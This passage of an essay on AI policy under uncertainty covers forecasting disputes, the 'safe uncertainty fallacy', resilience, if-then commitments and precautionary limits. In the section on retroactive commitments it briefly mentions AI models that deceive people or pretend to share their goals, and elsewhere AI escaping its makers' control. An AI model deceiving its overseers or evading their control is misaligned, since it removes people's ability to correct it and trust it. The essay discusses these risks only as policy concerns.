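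Narayanan and Kapoor still expect defenders to cope. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they became mainly a tool for defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than an attacker can. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that in the early internet, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They don't expect AI's effect on security to be smooth by default either, so even someone who shares their view of the economy has a reason to prepare.

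### Why not prepare for an alien invasion?

Past surprise doesn't mean that anything could happen. If it did, governments would have to prepare for everything. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about aliens. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, even after being reminded that experts have often been wrong.

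Scott Alexander argues the other way in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. He says nobody could know what would happen next, but it would be foolish not to worry.

Both examples are convincing, but in Alexander's story somebody has seen the ship. So before a government prepares for a possible future, it should ask for a chain of steps that could lead there and some evidence that the early steps are happening. AI that greatly speeds up AI research passes this test, because people can describe how it would work and METR has measured faster progress at Anthropic. AI that helps a beginner make a biological weapon also passes, because companies can test for that ability and OpenAI has raised its own rating of the risk. An AI that escapes its makers by using undiscovered laws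 of physics does not pass.

Without a test like this, very large stakes can justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the possible benefits may be infinite too. If both are infinite, multiplying them by tiny probabilities doesn't show which choice is better.

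### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that unpredictability is a reason to go ahead with AI. He points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and he recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction by AI. He thinks that people who argue about the details for long enough come to believe they can predict the future, and that they become gloomier because destruction is so easy to describe.

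Alexander used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considered three possibilities.

Alexander reaches opposite estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI depending on which past events he counts. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But in about a dozen cases, a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. He sees no way to choose between the two counts without arguing about AI itself.

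Counting possibilities doesn't tell us how likely extinction is. Treating it as one of a hundred equally likely possibilities gives it a 1 per cent chance, but anyone can make that figure smaller by inventing more possibilities. Cowen's claim that each specific scenario is unlikely doesn't show that disaster is unlikely, because many scenarios can end the same way. If there are fifty scenarios with a 2 per cent chance each, and ten of them end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

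A danger can be worth preparing for before anyone proves that it exists. Alexander recalls that doctors said early on that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread from person to person. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander is right about all three, but ignorance isn't a reason for alarm either. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, "AI will kill everyone" would also get 50 per cent. But if we listed three outcomes (extinction, decline and prosperity) and treated them as equally likely, extinction would get 33 per cent. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, so ignorance doesn't support any particular number. As a commenter on the forum post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI*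 wrote, radical uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

Alexander's own estimate at the time was also 33 per cent, but he said he had reached it by thinking about the question for a long time. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he makes the same complaint about some of Cotra's critics. They noticed that her model could be wrong and kept believing that everything would stay normal, although the model could just as easily have put the date too late, as it seems to have done.

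Cowen also has a better argument, in a passage that Alexander doesn't quote. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that if Americans wait, they may get a Chinese version of the same problem. This compares the uncertainty of going ahead with that of stopping, so it isn't the fallacy. But it is an argument only against stopping, not against building a testing laboratory, and Cowen himself has paid for some research on making AI do what people intend.

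### Three ways to prepare

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe three groups of policies that they think would help whatever happens. Governments could protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They could hire more technical experts and require AI developers to be open about risky systems. They could also set up early warning systems, collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. Even if AI progress stalled, better-defended hospitals and closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA would still be useful against ordinary criminals and terrorists.

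Winter and Bullock, who work on law and AI, have a similar plan with a larger budget. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They admit that most of this would be redundant if progress levelled off, but they would spend almost without limit because they think even a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. But a 5 per cent chance does not by itself justify almost unlimited spending. A 10-billion-dollar programme with a 5 per cent chance of working breaks even only if success is worth 200 billion dollars, and a government could spend the money on many other things that might prevent a disaster.

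Resilience also requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools and hospitals to improve their security. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that American governments are bad at this. As of May 2026, they could point to no concrete federal action even on auditing and transparency, which people on both sides of the debate support.

Another way to prepare is to agree in advance on what would trigger an expensive response. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that a company or regulator choose a dangerous ability, such as giving an amateur expert advice on making chemical or biological weapons. Developers would need strong protections only for models with that ability. If AI stalled before reaching the trigger, they would have paid only for testing and planning.

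Past surprise affects the capability level at which preparation should start. Suppose protections take a year to build and must be ready when AI can do projects that take a person a month, or 167 hours. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in that year, so work has to start when models reach about 21 hours. If horizons might double every three months, work has to start at about 10 hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already above 10 hours in February 2026.

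The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had promised a few years ago to pause if certain triggers were met. It imagines triggers from 2020, such as an AI that seems to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. Models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, so the post argues that companies should pause now. Nobody had made such a promise, though, and people may have learned since 2020 that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they sounded, but a company that wanted to ignore a real warning could say the same thing.

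Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A company may have good reasons to revise a commitment, but outsiders can't rely on one that the company can revise alone when it becomes hard to keep.

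Finally, governments could limit development before anyone has demonstrated the harm. In the strictest version, a developer would have to prove that a system was safe before building it. This could give the most protection if progress were fast, but would do the most harm if the danger never came. Winter and Bullock compare it to the regulation of nuclear power, which they think made clean energy so expensive that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution.

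Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that limits would work for long. Countries could restrict nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To gain more than a few months, governments would have to control what people publish. The United States tried to do this with encryption software until court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back.

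A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to fix their software, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor accept testing before release. Their point about rivals catching up is weaker against a treaty that slowed everyone. But Winter and Bullock thought in April 2026 that such a treaty had no realistic chance in the near future.

| Preparation | Cost if progress stalls | Protection if progress is fast |
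|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Public money, some of it still useful against other threats | Reduces harm from misuse, but probably does less about AI that escapes control |
| Triggered commitments | Testing and planning | Good if tests find the danger early and companies keep their word |
| Precautionary limits | Lost products and discoveries, and more power for the few companies allowed to continue | Potentially the most if other countries join, perhaps a few months if they don't |

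### Where people with opposite forecasts agree

A wide forecast favours starting with resilience and triggers, because it gives more weight to slow progress, and little is lost by having these measures if progress is slow. People with very different expectations already support much of this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who expects fast progress, presented Winter and Bullock's plan as a third way between regulating and not regulating in *Import AI 456* (2026). *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but says their policies may be right for the opposite reason, since an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent. In 2024, Transformer's *What Would Evidence-Based AI Policy* noted that people calling for evidence-based policy wanted a plan linking specific abilities and harms to specific responses, which is very close to what Karnofsky proposed.

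People who fear different outcomes from AI disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage such models, because they spread power and let more people build defences. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also think compromise is unlikely to work here, because people who fear superintelligence want to keep AI in a few hands, which is what people who fear its misuse by companies and governments want to avoid.

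A wider forecast doesn't settle this disagreement, because it gives weight to both fears. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a government that changed its mind could stop only later releases. Restrictions are hard to undo too. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations tend to outlast the reasons for them, and the few companies allowed to build powerful AI would have the money and the motive to keep the restrictions in place.
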